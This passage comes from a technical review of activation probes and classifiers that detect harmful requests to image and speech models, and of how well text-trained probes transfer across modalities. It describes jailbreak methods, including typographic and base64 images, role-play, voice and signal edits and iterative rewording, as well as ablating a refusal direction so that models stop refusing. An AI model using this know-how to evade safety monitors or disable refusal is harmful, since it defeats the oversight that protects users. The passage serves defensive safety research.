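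The team also tested the classifier on images containing disguised harmful requests. It caught all the requests written in rotated or mirrored letters, but only 0.4% of those written in base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits. If Molmo couldn't decode the strings, its activations wouldn't have represented the harm, and a low score would be reasonable. The base64 images therefore work as a rough check for false alarms, and the low detection rate suggests that the classifier doesn't simply flag everything unfamiliar.

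The test on base64 images isn't a very good check, because an image of meaningless characters may resemble the harmless training examples from MM-Vet, which tests whether models can read text in images. Llama Guard 3 Vision, a separate safety model, flagged 98.8% of the same images. Without harmless sentences in base64 for comparison, we can't tell whether it decoded the requests or treated any coded text as suspicious.

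The speech classifier averaged 93.1% over nine test sets. For six of them, the researchers also report results for the same prompts as English text.

| Test set | Speech, *OMNIGUARD* | Text, *OMNIGUARD* | Text, Llama Guard 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 98.9% | 90.0% | 98.1% |
| Simple Safety Tests | 97.0% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| HarmBench | 96.0% | 92.0% | 97.3% |
| SALAD-Bench | 94.2% | 90.2% | 67.0% |
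| Forbidden Questions | 90.4% | 93.3% | 78.8% |
| Jigsaw comments | 82.0% | 93.2% | 72.2% |

Jigsaw is the most informative of these tests because it also contains harmless items, and the speech classifier did worst on it. Part of the drop from 93.2% to 82.0% could come from false alarms. The text classifier also used a different and much larger model, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of speech alone. Kokoro produced both the training recordings and the recordings for all six tests, so the results are weak evidence of how the speech classifier would handle human voices, accents or background noise.

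### HiddenDetect and the words of a refusal

Jiang, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *HiddenDetect*, look for signs that a model is about to refuse instead of training a classifier. Wu and colleagues adapted their score for scene states from this method, which works as follows:

1. The researchers give the model harmful requests with images and collect words that are common in its refusals. They add related words that score highly in its activations. The final list has 20 entries, including "sorry", "unfortunately", "illegal" and "dangerous".
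2. They build a vector *r* with a 1 for each listed word and a 0 for every other word in the vocabulary.
3. At each layer, they convert the last token's activation *h* into word scores, *z* = hW, where *W* is the matrix the model normally uses to choose its next word.
4. They calculate the cosine similarity between *z* and *r*, add up the results over a range of layers, and flag the prompt if the total exceeds a threshold.

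The similarity at one layer is

F = z·r / (‖z‖ ‖r‖)

With a vocabulary of only five words, "sorry", "illegal", "cake", "steps" and "the", the vector *r* would be (1, 1, 0, 0, 0). A harmful request with the word scores (4, 2, 1, 2, 0) would get F = 6 / (5 × 1.41), or 0.85. A question about baking with the scores (0, 1, 4, 2, 2) would get 0.14.

HiddenDetect is nearly a linear probe. Its numerator, z·r, equals the dot product of *h* with the sum of the columns of *W* for the listed words, so that sum serves as the probe's weights. Unlike a linear probe, it also divides by the length of *z*.

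To choose the layers, Jiang and colleagues run a few safe and unsafe prompts through the model and subtract the average *F* for the safe ones from the average for the unsafe ones. They use the range from the first to the last layer where this difference is larger than in the final layer. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, this gave layers 16 to 29. HiddenDetect therefore needs some labelled examples, including ones with images, even though it doesn't train any weights.

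The table gives AUROC on two sets of typed prompts and two sets with images.

| Model | XSTest, typed | FigStep requests, typed | FigStep images | MM-SafetyBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 0.868 | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.997 |
| CogVLM | 0.834 | 0.962 | 0.823 | 0.991 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 0.762 | 0.866 | 0.764 | 0.910 |

Moving the FigStep requests from typed text into images lowered AUROC by 0.10 to 0.14, but the comparison is uneven because the two tests used different harmless prompts. A separate test on LLaVA used MM-Vet as the harmless set for both formats, and AUROC was 0.925 for text and 0.830 for images.

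Layer choice mattered most for the typographic images. In that separate test, using all layers gave an AUROC of 0.640, and leaving out the chosen layers gave 0.502, about the same as guessing. However, one of the unsafe prompts used to choose the layers was in FigStep's format, so these layers may work less well on other attacks.

The near-perfect results on MM-SafetyBench are surprising, because Zou and colleagues got only 65% accuracy on requests from that benchmark, even with probes trained on images. One likely reason is the choice of harmless examples. Zou and colleagues used the same kinds of image for both classes, whereas Jiang and colleagues compared the harmful requests with ordinary MM-Vet questions, so differences in image type or question style could have made the classes easier to separate. The models and layers also differed, so this probably isn't the whole explanation.

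HiddenDetect has a more basic weakness. It detects refusal rather than harm, so it may miss successful jailbreaks, which are requests the model doesn't refuse.

The team's own measurements support this. The refusal signal was weaker and peaked at later layers for indirect requests than for direct ones. The peak was latest with generated pictures, and attacks succeeded more often when it was late. The detector may still catch some of these requests, because middle layers can contain a refusal signal that later layers override. Harmful content may also raise the signal for words like "illegal" and "dangerous" when the model isn't going to refuse.

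### VLMGuard and unlabelled prompts

A company with millions of users has plenty of prompts but few labels. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *VLMGuard*, try to train a detector on such data by assuming that harmful prompts are rare and therefore stand out. They take the last-token activation *f* of each image-and-text prompt at one layer and subtract the average μ over all prompts. Next they find the *k* directions *v* along which the prompts vary most, and calculate

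κ = (1/k) Σⱼ λⱼ [(f − μ)·vⱼ]²

where λⱼ is larger for directions with more variation. Prompts with a high κ get the provisional label "malicious" and the rest get "benign". A small neural network then learns from these labels.

Harmful prompts should be easier to detect when they are rare. If 0.5% of prompts are harmful, the average activation across all prompts lies only 0.5% of the way from the harmless average to the harmful one, so harmful prompts tend to be further from the overall average. If 90% were harmful, the harmless prompts should tend to be further from it instead. Yet Fang and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.958 even at 90%, so rarity can't fully explain why the method works.

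The provisional labels can be poor. In one test with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, six of the 1,281 training prompts were harmful. The method labelled 20 as malicious, but 15 of those were harmless. The network trained on these labels still reached an AUROC of 0.920. However, the researchers also used 100 labelled prompts to choose the layer, the number of directions and the cut-off for κ.

Unlike the other two papers, this one reports false alarms. On one pair of datasets, where the AUROC was 0.944, the results at three thresholds were:

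| False-alarm rate | Recall |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 33.3% |
| 1% | 74.5% |
| 10.8% | 95% |

The first row is only a rough estimate because the test had 558 harmless prompts, and 0.1% of them is less than one prompt. If 0.5% of prompts were harmful, nearly three-quarters of the alarms at the second row's threshold would be false.

Fang and colleagues also checked whether the detector had merely learned to recognise datasets. On harmful and harmless prompts from a single collection, VLGuard, its AUROC was 0.911. This suggests it had learned more than that, though prompts within one collection can still differ in wording. On a related test, the same method scored 0.920 with a vision-language model and 0.797 with a text-only model that received no images, so much of the signal seems to come from the typed question.

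In the paper's examples, requests for medical or financial advice about a picture scored much higher than requests to describe the same picture. VLGuard labels such advice requests as unsafe, but many companies would want their models to answer them. A detector trained on one dataset's labels may therefore flag requests that some developers allow.

Using the last token gave an AUROC of 0.920, averaging over all tokens gave 0.875, and using a token one-third of the way through the text gave 0.829. *OMNIGUARD* averages over all tokens, so it might do better with the last one, although its models and training data are different.

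The results for typographic images look even better, with an AUROC of 0.957 for VLMGuard and only 0.599 for HiddenDetect. But the paper describes turning only the harmful prompts into images of text, all with the same typed instruction. A detector could separate these from the ordinary harmless prompts by the image format or the typed instruction alone. Putting harmless sentences into the same format would make this a much better test.

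### Harmful requests that the model answers

The study by Fang and colleagues indirectly tests HiddenDetect's main weakness, its dependence on refusal. A larger Qwen model judged Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers to 94 to 98% of the harmful test prompts unsafe. Qwen2.5-VL-7B therefore rarely refused, so a detector of this kind should have struggled.

HiddenDetect's AUROC on the three test sets was 0.833, 0.703 and 0.760, while VLMGuard reached 0.981, 0.944 and 0.920 using activations from the same model. The difference was about as large on VLGuard alone, at 0.688 against 0.911. This suggests that the activations often contained information about the harm that a classifier could detect but the refusal words didn't capture, even though the model answered.

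HiddenDetect still did better than guessing, so some sign of refusal or risk may remain in prompts that the model goes on to answer. The gap between HiddenDetect and VLMGuard also depends on the model. In LLaVA-1.6-7B, HiddenDetect averaged 0.885 and VLMGuard 0.930. Since VLMGuard was trained on images and text together, its success doesn't show that a text-trained probe would have detected the same harm.

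| Detector | Learned from | Position read | Tested on | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *OMNIGUARD*, images | Labelled image-and-question pairs | Average of all tokens | Harmful requests with images | Not reported |
| *OMNIGUARD*, speech | Labelled prompts as synthetic speech | Average of all tokens | Mostly harmful speech | Not reported separately |
| HiddenDetect | Refusal words and a few labelled prompts, some with images | Last token, several layers | Harmful and harmless prompts, with and without images | Not reported at a fixed threshold |
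| VLMGuard | Unlabelled image-and-text prompts and 100 labelled ones | Last token, one layer | Harmful and harmless image-and-text prompts | 1% at 74.5% recall |

### Probes that AI companies use

Google DeepMind and Anthropic each published a detailed paper on probes in January 2026, but the main experiments in both papers use text. The companies may have tested images or audio without publishing the results, or may have reported them elsewhere.

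The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected to detect cyberattack requests flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts. It missed 8.6% of short attacks, 26.3% of attacks spread over several turns, and 42.5% of attacks that another model had disguised as stories. So even within text, the miss rate depends heavily on the form of the attack.

Their work on long prompts suggests that a probe can be adapted to a new kind of input either by training it on that input or by changing how it combines information across tokens. A probe that learns which tokens to weight most heavily missed 87.9% of attacks in long prompts after training only on short ones. Training it on long prompts reduced this to 1.3%, but took 22 times the resources. The probe the team selected, which takes the highest average over any ten neighbouring tokens, missed only 3.0% without any long prompts in training.

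Taking the highest average works if at least a few neighbouring tokens get high scores. They often will in a long typed prompt, because it contains the harmful sentence in ordinary words. With a photo of a lock and a vague question, there may be no high-scoring tokens, in which case developers would probably have to train on images.

Anthropic's system monitors the answer as well as the request. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a linear probe that reads activations from all layers at every token while the model writes. It smooths the scores over recent tokens, so a single odd token is less likely to raise an alarm. If the smoothed score passes a threshold, a separate language model examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

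z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

An exchange can start harmlessly and become harmful later, but the label applies to the whole exchange, so ordinary training would push the probe to flag the harmless opening too. The researchers avoid this by giving each position a weight proportional to exp(z/τ), where *z* is the smoothed score and τ sets how strongly the highest scores dominate, so positions that look harmless count for little. This weighting would suit an exchange in which a user sends a photo of a lock and asks "how do I do this?", because the danger may become clear only in the answer.

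Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05%. Some of the flagged exchanges may have been harmful, so the 0.05% is not exactly a false-alarm rate. Testers also spent about 1,700 hours trying to get past the system with requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and found one serious weakness.

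Anthropic could test the first stage on images by preparing each request as both typed text and an image, pairing both versions with the same model answer, and comparing how often the probe sends each version to the second classifier.

Anthropic has since used probes to monitor for cyber misuse too. *Section 3*, a third-party summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, lists three categories of activity that they cover.

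Text-trained probes may need less adaptation for speech than for images in some products. Anthropic counts voice dictation as text input for Claude Sonnet 5.5, which it released in September 2026. If the model receives only a transcript, a text-trained probe can process the request like a typed prompt. Models such as LLaMA-Omni process audio directly, so a probe has to read activations that come from audio.

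## Spoken requests: does the text direction carry over to speech?

Plain speech looks like a favourable case for a text-trained probe, because a recording of someone asking how to open a neighbour's front door without a key contains the same words as the typed request. But a search found no study that trained a harmfulness probe on typed requests, applied it unchanged to spoken ones and reported the AUROC. Probe papers often leave other modalities to future work, as *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) does after testing probes on three collections of typed prompts. *OMNIGUARD*'s speech classifier was trained on recordings, so its scores don't measure transfer from text to speech.

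Most of the evidence comes from studies of refusal, and it seems contradictory. Foo and Lee weakened a model's refusal of spoken requests by removing one direction from its activations, and a direction calculated from typed prompts worked almost as well as one calculated from speech. But *SARSteer* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that vectors calculated from speech fail to make models refuse, and concludes that speech activations are unsuitable for safety steering.

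### Removing one direction from a speech model

Foo and Lee took 588 harmful prompts in 14 categories from three text benchmarks, mostly from AdvBench. They paired each with a harmless prompt from the same area, such as a request for malware with a question about how incident responders contain malware. A text-to-speech program then read all 1,176 prompts aloud, word for word.

At each layer they tested, the researchers took the difference of means between harmful and harmless recordings at the last token, scaled to length one. They then removed this direction, *r*, from every token's activation at that layer:

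h⊥ = h − (h·r) r

They also rescaled each activation to its original length. In the main test, they fitted the direction on some harm categories and measured its effect on four others.

The measure was the model's leaning towards refusal at the first word of its answer:

G = log P(refusal openers) − log P(compliance openers)

Refusal openers include "I'm" and "Unfortunately", and compliance openers include "Sure" and "Here". In Qwen2.5-Omni, harmful recordings had an average margin of 6.85, so refusal openers were typically about 940 times as likely as compliance openers. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the margin to −0.25, slightly favouring compliance.

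| Where the direction was removed | Change in G |
|---|---|
| Projector, one direction | −0.013 |
| Projector, 16 directions | −0.14 |
| Layer 8 | −0.10 |
| Layer 14 | −2.51 |
| Layer 16 | −7.10 |
| Layer 17 | −9.19 |
| Layer 20 | −5.43 |

Adding back each recording's original component along the direction at layer 16 restored 95% of the lost margin. Adding the average difference between harmful and harmless recordings to harmless ones raised their margin by 7.24. Removing random directions had almost no effect.

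The projector may still carry information about harm. When Foo and Lee set the audio encoder's output to zero for 16 recordings, the margin fell by 4.7, so the model does depend on what passes through the projector. They averaged each recording's frames before fitting the projector direction, which could hide a signal that lasts only as long as one word. They also measured AUROC only inside the language model, so their study doesn't show how well a probe at the projector would work.

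The other four models showed the same broad pattern, with much larger effects inside the language model than at the connection to the audio encoder.

| Model | Harmful recordings refused | Layer | Change in G | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 100% | 16 | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 60% | 18 | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | 20 | −4.22 | 24% |
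| Ultravox | 83% | 20 | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | 20 | −6.03 | 0% |

The last column shows that a change in the first word can mean very little. Ultravox and DeSTA started with higher margins, which may be why they kept refusing. The Audio Flamingo figure isn't comparable with the others because the researchers fitted and tested its direction on the same recordings.

Foo and Lee dropped a sixth model, LLaMA-Omni, because it refused almost nothing. *OMNIGUARD*'s speech classifier uses activations from that model. If the classifier's high scores reflect harm and not just the choice of datasets, LLaMA-Omni can represent harm in a spoken request without refusing the request.

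### What a cosine of 0.76 means for a probe

Foo and Lee found a text direction by giving Qwen2.5-Omni's language model the same prompts in typed form. Removing this direction while the model processed speech had 99% of the effect of removing the speech direction at layer 16. Removing the speech direction while the model processed typed prompts had 73% of the effect of removing the text direction. The two directions were strongly similar, with a cosine similarity of 0.76, whereas two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions would have a cosine similarity near zero.

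The cosine lets us work out part of what a text-trained probe would find. Let Δ be the average activation for harmful speech minus the average for harmless speech. The speech direction points along Δ, so scores along it differ between the classes by the full length of Δ. Along the text direction *t*, they differ by

t·Δ = ‖Δ‖ cos θ = 0.76 ‖Δ‖

A probe that used *t* would therefore keep 76% of the gap between the class averages. This much follows from the geometry alone, but the AUROC also depends on how much scores vary within each class. If they follow bell curves with the same spread along both directions, then

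AUROC = Φ(d / √2)

where *d* is the gap divided by the spread, and Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. The table starts from three possible AUROCs for the speech direction. The highest, 0.997, is the lowest value that Foo and Lee found at any layer they tested in the language model.

| AUROC, speech direction | AUROC, text direction | Recall at 1% false alarms, speech direction | Recall at 1% false alarms, text direction |
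|---|---|---|---|
| 0.997 | 0.98 | 94% | 73% |
| 0.95 | 0.89 | 50% | 29% |
| 0.90 | 0.84 | 30% | 17% |

If harmful and harmless recordings are as easy to tell apart as in this dataset, a text-trained probe should still rank them very well, but at a strict threshold it could miss about four times as many harmful requests. If the prompts are harder to tell apart, the loss in ranking would also be larger.

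These estimates could be too optimistic for two reasons. First, the difference of about 40 degrees means the text direction could respond to features of speech unrelated to harm, such as the length of the recording, which would increase the spread. Second, the table assumes that someone has reset the threshold using harmless speech, because the cosine doesn't measure any offset that speech adds to the scores. Tsatsos found that a threshold could fail badly when only the typed prompts changed, so it would be surprising if a threshold set on text always still worked on speech.

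A logistic-regression probe could do better or worse, because its weights needn't point along the difference of means.

The text direction can capture only 76% of the gap and still have 99% of the effect on refusal. The effect of removing a direction depends on how much of the activation lies along it and on how strongly later layers respond to that part. If refusal responds 1.3 times as strongly to the text direction, the two factors roughly cancel, since 0.76 × 1.3 ≈ 0.99. This stronger response would make sense if the refusal mechanism came from safety training on text, and it would also help explain why the speech direction works less well on typed prompts. The 99% figure measures the effect on refusal, not the share of detection that carries over.

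*Safety Geometry Collapse in Multimodal LLMs and Adaptive Drift Correction* (2026) reports that non-text inputs shrink the usable separation along a text-aligned refusal direction. The 24% loss of the gap that Foo and Lee found would fit that description, although their result is for one layer of one model.

### Templates, paraphrases and synthetic voices

The harmful prompts were ordinary instructions and the harmless ones came from templates, so a direction could separate them partly by sentence form. When Foo and Lee replaced the templates with natural harmless questions from XSTest and fitted the direction again, its effect at layer 16 fell from −7.10 to −1.79. Some of that drop may have come from XSTest's alarming-sounding questions, since fitting against them would remove any part of the direction that only responds to words like "kill". The new direction's effect was still far stronger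 at layer 16 than at layer 8, where it was −0.03.

The templates also make the cosine of 0.76 harder to interpret, because both directions came from the same prompts and could contain the same difference in sentence form. As an extreme, invented example, suppose the typed classes differ by (1.8, 1, 0) and the spoken ones by (1.8, 0, 1), where the first entry reflects sentence form and the others reflect harm. The cosine is 0.76, even though the harm components are perpendicular. A text-trained probe would separate these recordings easily, but it would give equal average scores to harmful and harmless recordings phrased the same way. The real harm components probably overlap more than this, but measuring how much would require repeating the transfer test with natural harmless prompts.

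Shared wording alone doesn't explain the result. Foo and Lee had a language model paraphrase prompts so that fewer than 30% of the words overlapped with the original, then fitted the direction on 541 other pairs. Removing the direction had 75% as much effect on 47 recordings of the paraphrased prompts as on the original recordings.

The AUROC of at least 0.997 warrants similar caution. Besides the templates, the test recordings shared harm categories with the training recordings, whereas the removal tests used new categories. Detection was already near perfect at layer 8, where removing the direction had very little effect. Removing the directions at layers 8 to 15 together lowered the margin by 6.01, so the early signal may matter in combination, but layer 15 alone could account for much of that drop.

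The contrast between layer 16 and the projector held up with three more synthetic voices, but Foo and Lee tested no human recordings. With two of these voices, removing the direction also lowered the margin for safe XSTest prompts by about 2.9, compared with 6.8 and 7.6 for unsafe ones. They therefore describe the direction as linked to refusal, not as a pure measure of harm.

### How SARSteer works

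Lin and colleagues wanted to make speech models refuse more harmful requests without retraining them. They took spoken versions of FigStep's questions and had a language model rewrite each one as a similar harmless question. For example, "How can I make a fake bank statement?" became "How can I obtain an official bank statement?" The two questions in each pair are closer in form than in Foo and Lee's pairs. The model received each recording with a typed instruction to answer it in detailed steps.

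The team first calculated two steering vectors from the last-token activations for speech:

v_h2s = mean(harmless) − mean(harmful)

v_c2r = mean(harmful, refused) − mean(harmful, answered)

The names stand for "harmful to safe" and "compliance to refusal". One vector, scaled by 0.1, was added to the activations at each layer while the model generated its answer.

Their own method, SARSteer, calculates a different vector. It keeps the harmful recording the same and adds a typed sentence, "I cannot assist with that":

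v = mean(harmful speech + typed refusal) − mean(harmful speech)

This vector also made models refuse harmless requests, so the team removed the part that overlaps with ordinary variation among harmless recordings. If the columns of *U* are the ten directions along which those activations vary most, the final vector is

v⊥ = v − UUᵀv

The balanced refusal rate measures over-refusal by averaging the share of harmful requests refused and the share of harmless requests not refused. Without a defence, Qwen2-Audio refused 62% of harmful requests and 21.6% of harmless ones, so its balanced refusal rate was (62 + 78.4) / 2, or 70.2%. Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate, then the balanced refusal rate.

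| Model | No defence | v_h2s | v_c2r | SARSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 / 70.2% | 84.0 / 60.8% | 90.8 / 54.2% | 10.8 / 80.0% |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 / 61.4% | 72.4 / 68.8% | 30.7 / 79.7% | 10.0 / 88.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 42.0 / 71.8% | 58.8 / 50.8% | 52.3 / 53.8% | 31.2 / 80.2% |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 / 95.3% | 62.8 / 65.6% | 15.2 / 73.4% | 5.2 / 94.0% |
| Voxtral-Mini | 34.0 / 71.4% | 50.8 / 65.4% | 26.8 / 67.6% | 30.0 / 69.2% |

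SARSteer lowered attack success in all five models, though only slightly in Voxtral, where v_c2r did better. The absolute attack success rates are probably too high. The judge model flagged 226 of 500 responses as harmful, but human reviewers considered 43 of those safe, mostly because the tested model had refused and then explained the danger.

A simple explanation for the failure of v_h2s is that it points from harmful to harmless, so adding it should make a harmful request look safer and the model more willing to answer. Attack success rose in every model, as this predicts. Foo and Lee's direction, harmful minus harmless, has the opposite sign. The large rise in Kimi-Audio, from 15.6% to 72.4%, suggests that the speech vector is effective but points the wrong way for a defence. Reversing its sign would be an easy way to test this.

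The sign doesn't explain why v_c2r failed, because that vector should favour refusal. The vector may partly reflect topic. If a model refuses questions about weapons but answers questions about fraud, the vector will mix refusal with the difference between those topics. It could also be unreliable in models that answer few harmful requests, because one group would be small, but Qwen2-Audio refused around 60% and answered the rest, so both its groups should have been reasonably large. The result for Kimi-Audio is less of a failure than it looks. Attack success doubled, but refusals became more selective, as the difference between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests grew from 23 to 59 percentage points.

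### What a plot of speech activations can show

Lin and colleagues explain these failures with a t-SNE plot of Qwen2-Audio's activations. Typed harmful and harmless questions overlapped in an early layer and separated later, but spoken ones were already separate in the early layer. They conclude that speech has no shared space in which a vector could point from one class to the other.

The conclusion doesn't follow from the plot, because two separate groups still have a difference of means, and that is enough to define a steering direction. Early separation would help a probe, and it agrees with the high AUROC that Foo and Lee found at layer 8 of another model. The classes could separate so early because the audio encoder processes the whole recording before the language model starts.

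t-SNE also doesn't preserve directions or large distances, so it discards most of the information we'd need about a text-trained probe. Suppose typed harmful and harmless requests lie at (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and a text probe uses the first entry as its score.

| Case | Harmful speech | Harmless speech | Text probe's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction as text | (3, 20) | (−3, 20) | 3 and −3 |
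| Perpendicular direction | (0, 23) | (0, 17) | 0 and 0 |

In both cases, the spoken classes are 6 apart and far from the text classes. A t-SNE plot could look almost the same in both, with two pairs of groups, even though the text probe works perfectly in one case and not at all in the other. The cosine between the text and speech directions distinguishes the cases, as it is 1 in the first row and 0 in the second.

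As further evidence, the team used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two sets of matched items are arranged. Comparing harmful questions with their harmless counterparts gave a score of 0.67 when they were typed and 0.06 when they were spoken. CKA subtracts each set's average before comparing them, so moving one whole set further away wouldn't change the score. The low score for speech means that the harmful questions, such as the one about the fake bank statement, relate to one another differently from how their harmless counterparts do. CKA doesn't measure the gap between the classes or the angle between a text direction and a speech direction.

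### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The "text" directions in the two studies come from different inputs. Foo and Lee's comes from typed harmful and harmless requests, which is also how developers train most probes. SARSteer's comes from harmful speech with and without a typed refusal, so anything the recording contributes to both activations tends to cancel out. SARSteer's success shows that a refusal signal still works when the request is spoken, but not that a probe trained on typed requests could detect harm in speech.

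| Vector | Points from | Points to | Observed effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foo and Lee's, from text or speech | Harmless requests | Harmful requests | Removing it weakens refusal |
| v_h2s | Harmful speech | Harmless speech | Adding it weakens refusal |
| v_c2r | Harmful speech answered | Harmful speech refused | Adding it raises attack success in four of five models |
| SARSteer | Harmful speech | The same speech with a typed refusal | Adding it lowers attack success in all five |

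The first two rows agree, so only the v_c2r result is left to explain. Differences in strength may matter there. Foo and Lee added the full difference of means at a single layer when they tested harmless recordings, while Lin and colleagues added a tenth of it at every layer and at each new word.

A vector that steers well can be a poor detector. Lin and colleagues took the dot product of their final vector with the activations for harmful and harmless inputs, and the averages differed by 0.47 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, that corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.63. Foo and Lee's direction at layer 8 was a good detector but had little effect on refusal. A failure to steer with speech vectors is therefore weak evidence about whether a probe would work on speech.

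The models may also differ. Both studies included Qwen2.5-Omni and Voxtral, but the worst failures were in Qwen2-Audio and Kimi-Audio, which Foo and Lee didn't test. They also measured transfer between text and speech only in Qwen2.5-Omni, which may be an easy case.

*Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (Roh, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, 2026) gives some reason to think that how well a text direction carries over to speech depends on the model. The researchers fine-tuned models on harmless questions, either as recordings or as transcripts. In one comparison, training Audio Flamingo 3 on recordings raised its rate of harmful answers from 7.7% to 20.2%, while training on transcripts lowered it to 2.1%. For Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate was higher after training on transcripts (16.4%) than on recordings (9.4%). The researchers think that Audio Flamingo 3's projector puts speech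 far from the region where the model learned to refuse text, and that Qwen2.5-Omni keeps the two closer together. If so, a text-trained probe would probably do worse on speech in Audio Flamingo 3 than in Qwen2.5-Omni, even though both use the same 7-billion-parameter language model.

This is an inference from the effects of training, and Roh and colleagues didn't measure the angle between the text and speech directions. They calculated a refusal direction from 520 spoken prompts, but Qwen2.5-Omni had answered only one of them, so one side of the contrast is a single recording. They also say the retrained models still recognise harm and have only stopped refusing. Their evidence is that the audio encoder didn't change and the refusal signal in the late layers fell. A harmfulness probe inside the language model would test this more directly.

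### Does the model transcribe the request?

Speech might resemble text inside these models because the language model turns it into something like a transcript. Billa (2026), in *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, tested this by comparing speech models with a two-step system in which Whisper transcribes the recording and the same language model answers from the transcript. Ultravox and its two-step counterpart gave very similar answers. When sorting news stories by topic, their agreement was 0.93, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and when both were wrong they chose the same wrong topic 96% of the time. Qwen2-Audio matched its counterpart less closely, with agreement of 0.54 to 0.85 on tasks that should be answerable from the words alone.

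Billa then converted the activations at each layer into words. In Ultravox, almost none of the words matched the transcript at layer 12, but 15% did at layer 24 and 34% at layer 31. In Qwen2-Audio, matches peaked at 23%. The method can miss words that the model represents in a form unlike its output, so these figures are probably too low.

The evidence that the models need this text is less convincing. Erasing directions that predict the words lowered accuracy to zero or nearly zero on every task in both models, while erasing the same number of random directions often lowered it much less. But guessing among four news topics would give 25%, so a score of zero suggests that the models stopped giving usable answers. Billa also kept erasing those directions while the models wrote their answers, which could have prevented them from writing words at all.

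Evidence of an internal transcript is clearer in models that mix speech and text tokens in one sequence. Sternberg, Maimon and Adi (2026), in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text*, looked for each spoken word in the activations at its own position. In one Llama-based model, the right word was among the ten most likely at some layer for 62% of words in synthetic speech and 72% in natural recordings. A trained linear probe recovered 88% and 89%, respectively. The researchers hadn't trained these models to transcribe speech.

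Word recovery depends heavily on how the model was trained. In models the team trained itself, the method without a trained probe recovered 49% of words when the model started from a text model and saw speech and text mixed within sentences. Recovery fell to 4% without the mixed sentences and to 2% when the model started from random weights. These models receive speech as discrete tokens, so the figures may not apply to models that use an encoder and projector.

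If the models transcribe speech internally, that would explain why Foo and Lee's text direction works on speech, a possibility they mention. The paraphrase test doesn't rule it out, because a model could transcribe the paraphrase too. DeSTA, one of their five models, receives a written transcript along with the audio, so it doesn't have to produce its own.

If this explanation is right, a text-trained probe should work better on Ultravox than on Qwen2-Audio, and better in layers after the words have emerged. Researchers could check this by scoring the same requests as text and as speech at every layer of both models. The test would use human voices, natural harmless questions and a threshold set on typed prompts.

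For plainly spoken requests, developers can avoid the uncertainty by transcribing the audio and running the text-trained probe on the transcript. Billa's results suggest that this would also work well in noise. With background chatter as loud as the speaker, the system using Whisper lost 0.5 to 4.2 percentage points of accuracy on tasks that depend only on the words, while the speech models lost 3.9 to 12.7 points on two of those tasks. As with text in images, transcription takes extra computing, and the transcript can differ from what the model itself extracted from the input. The transcript would also leave out tone of voice, which may affect refusal. In an exploratory analysis of Qwen2-Audio, *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that neutral speech pointed towards refusal and emotional speech away from it.

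## Audio jailbreaks that change the voice, the mixture or the signal

A user could ask how to open a neighbour's front door without a key by speaking in a panicked voice, playing a recorded conversation between two people, or using software to speed up a clip. The request is the same each time, but the signal of harm inside the model may change. The audio encoder might lose the signal, leaving nothing for any probe to read. The activations might still represent the harm, but along another direction or below the probe's threshold, so a text-trained probe misses it. Or the probe might still be able to read the signal, even though the model answers the request. Most studies of audio jailbreaks record only the model's answer, which isn't enough to distinguish these cases.

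### What the attacks change

In *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models*, Feng, Li Liang and colleagues (2026) sort attacks by what they alter: the words, how a voice speaks them, the waveform, or the model's internal representation of the sound. They tested the first three kinds on ten open models, using spoken versions of 100 harmful requests.

| Change | Attempts per request | Requests answered |
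|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 7.1% |
| Wording: harmless tasks around the request | 1 | 16.5% |
| Wording: a standard text jailbreak, read aloud | 1 | 17.6% |
| Wording: role-play | 1 | 37.6% |
| Signal edits, such as speed, pitch or noise | 20 | 22.3% |
| Voice: accent, emotion, age, gender, speed or language | 20 | 45.8% |

The voice-changing attack, which looks the most dangerous, counts as a success if any of 20 attempts works. If each attempt had an independent 3% chance, at least one of 20 would succeed about 46% of the time. Attempts on the same request aren't independent, so the real rate per attempt is probably higher than 3%. Still, the result doesn't show that a typical change of voice makes a model less safe. The test also varied the language, with only 283 of the 2,000 recordings in English.

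Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *JALMBench*, with 12 models, eight attacks and more than 245,000 recordings based on 246 harmful requests. On average, the models answered 17.0% of the plain requests when typed and 21.5% when spoken. They averaged 22.1 to 24.5% for requests in British, Indian and Australian accents, and 21.5% for recordings by human speakers. The success rate rose with the number of attempts, to 54.2% with 18 edited versions of each request and 88.9% with 600.

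AdvWave has the highest success rate, 96.2%. JALMBench classes it as an audio attack, but in the version that reached this rate, GPT-4o rewrites the request for up to 30 rounds and a speech program reads out each new wording. Another attack, which tries 40 persuasive rewordings, succeeded on 90.4% of requests when spoken and 86.3% when typed. So the most successful attacks in the benchmark mainly change the words, and at least one works almost as well without audio.

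### What could happen to the harm signal

If an audio attack also changes the wording, the wording alone may explain a low probe score. The Gemini probe often missed typed attacks disguised as stories, and it would probably have the same problem with spoken role-play. Scoring the same role-play as typed text would show how much of the failure comes from speech.

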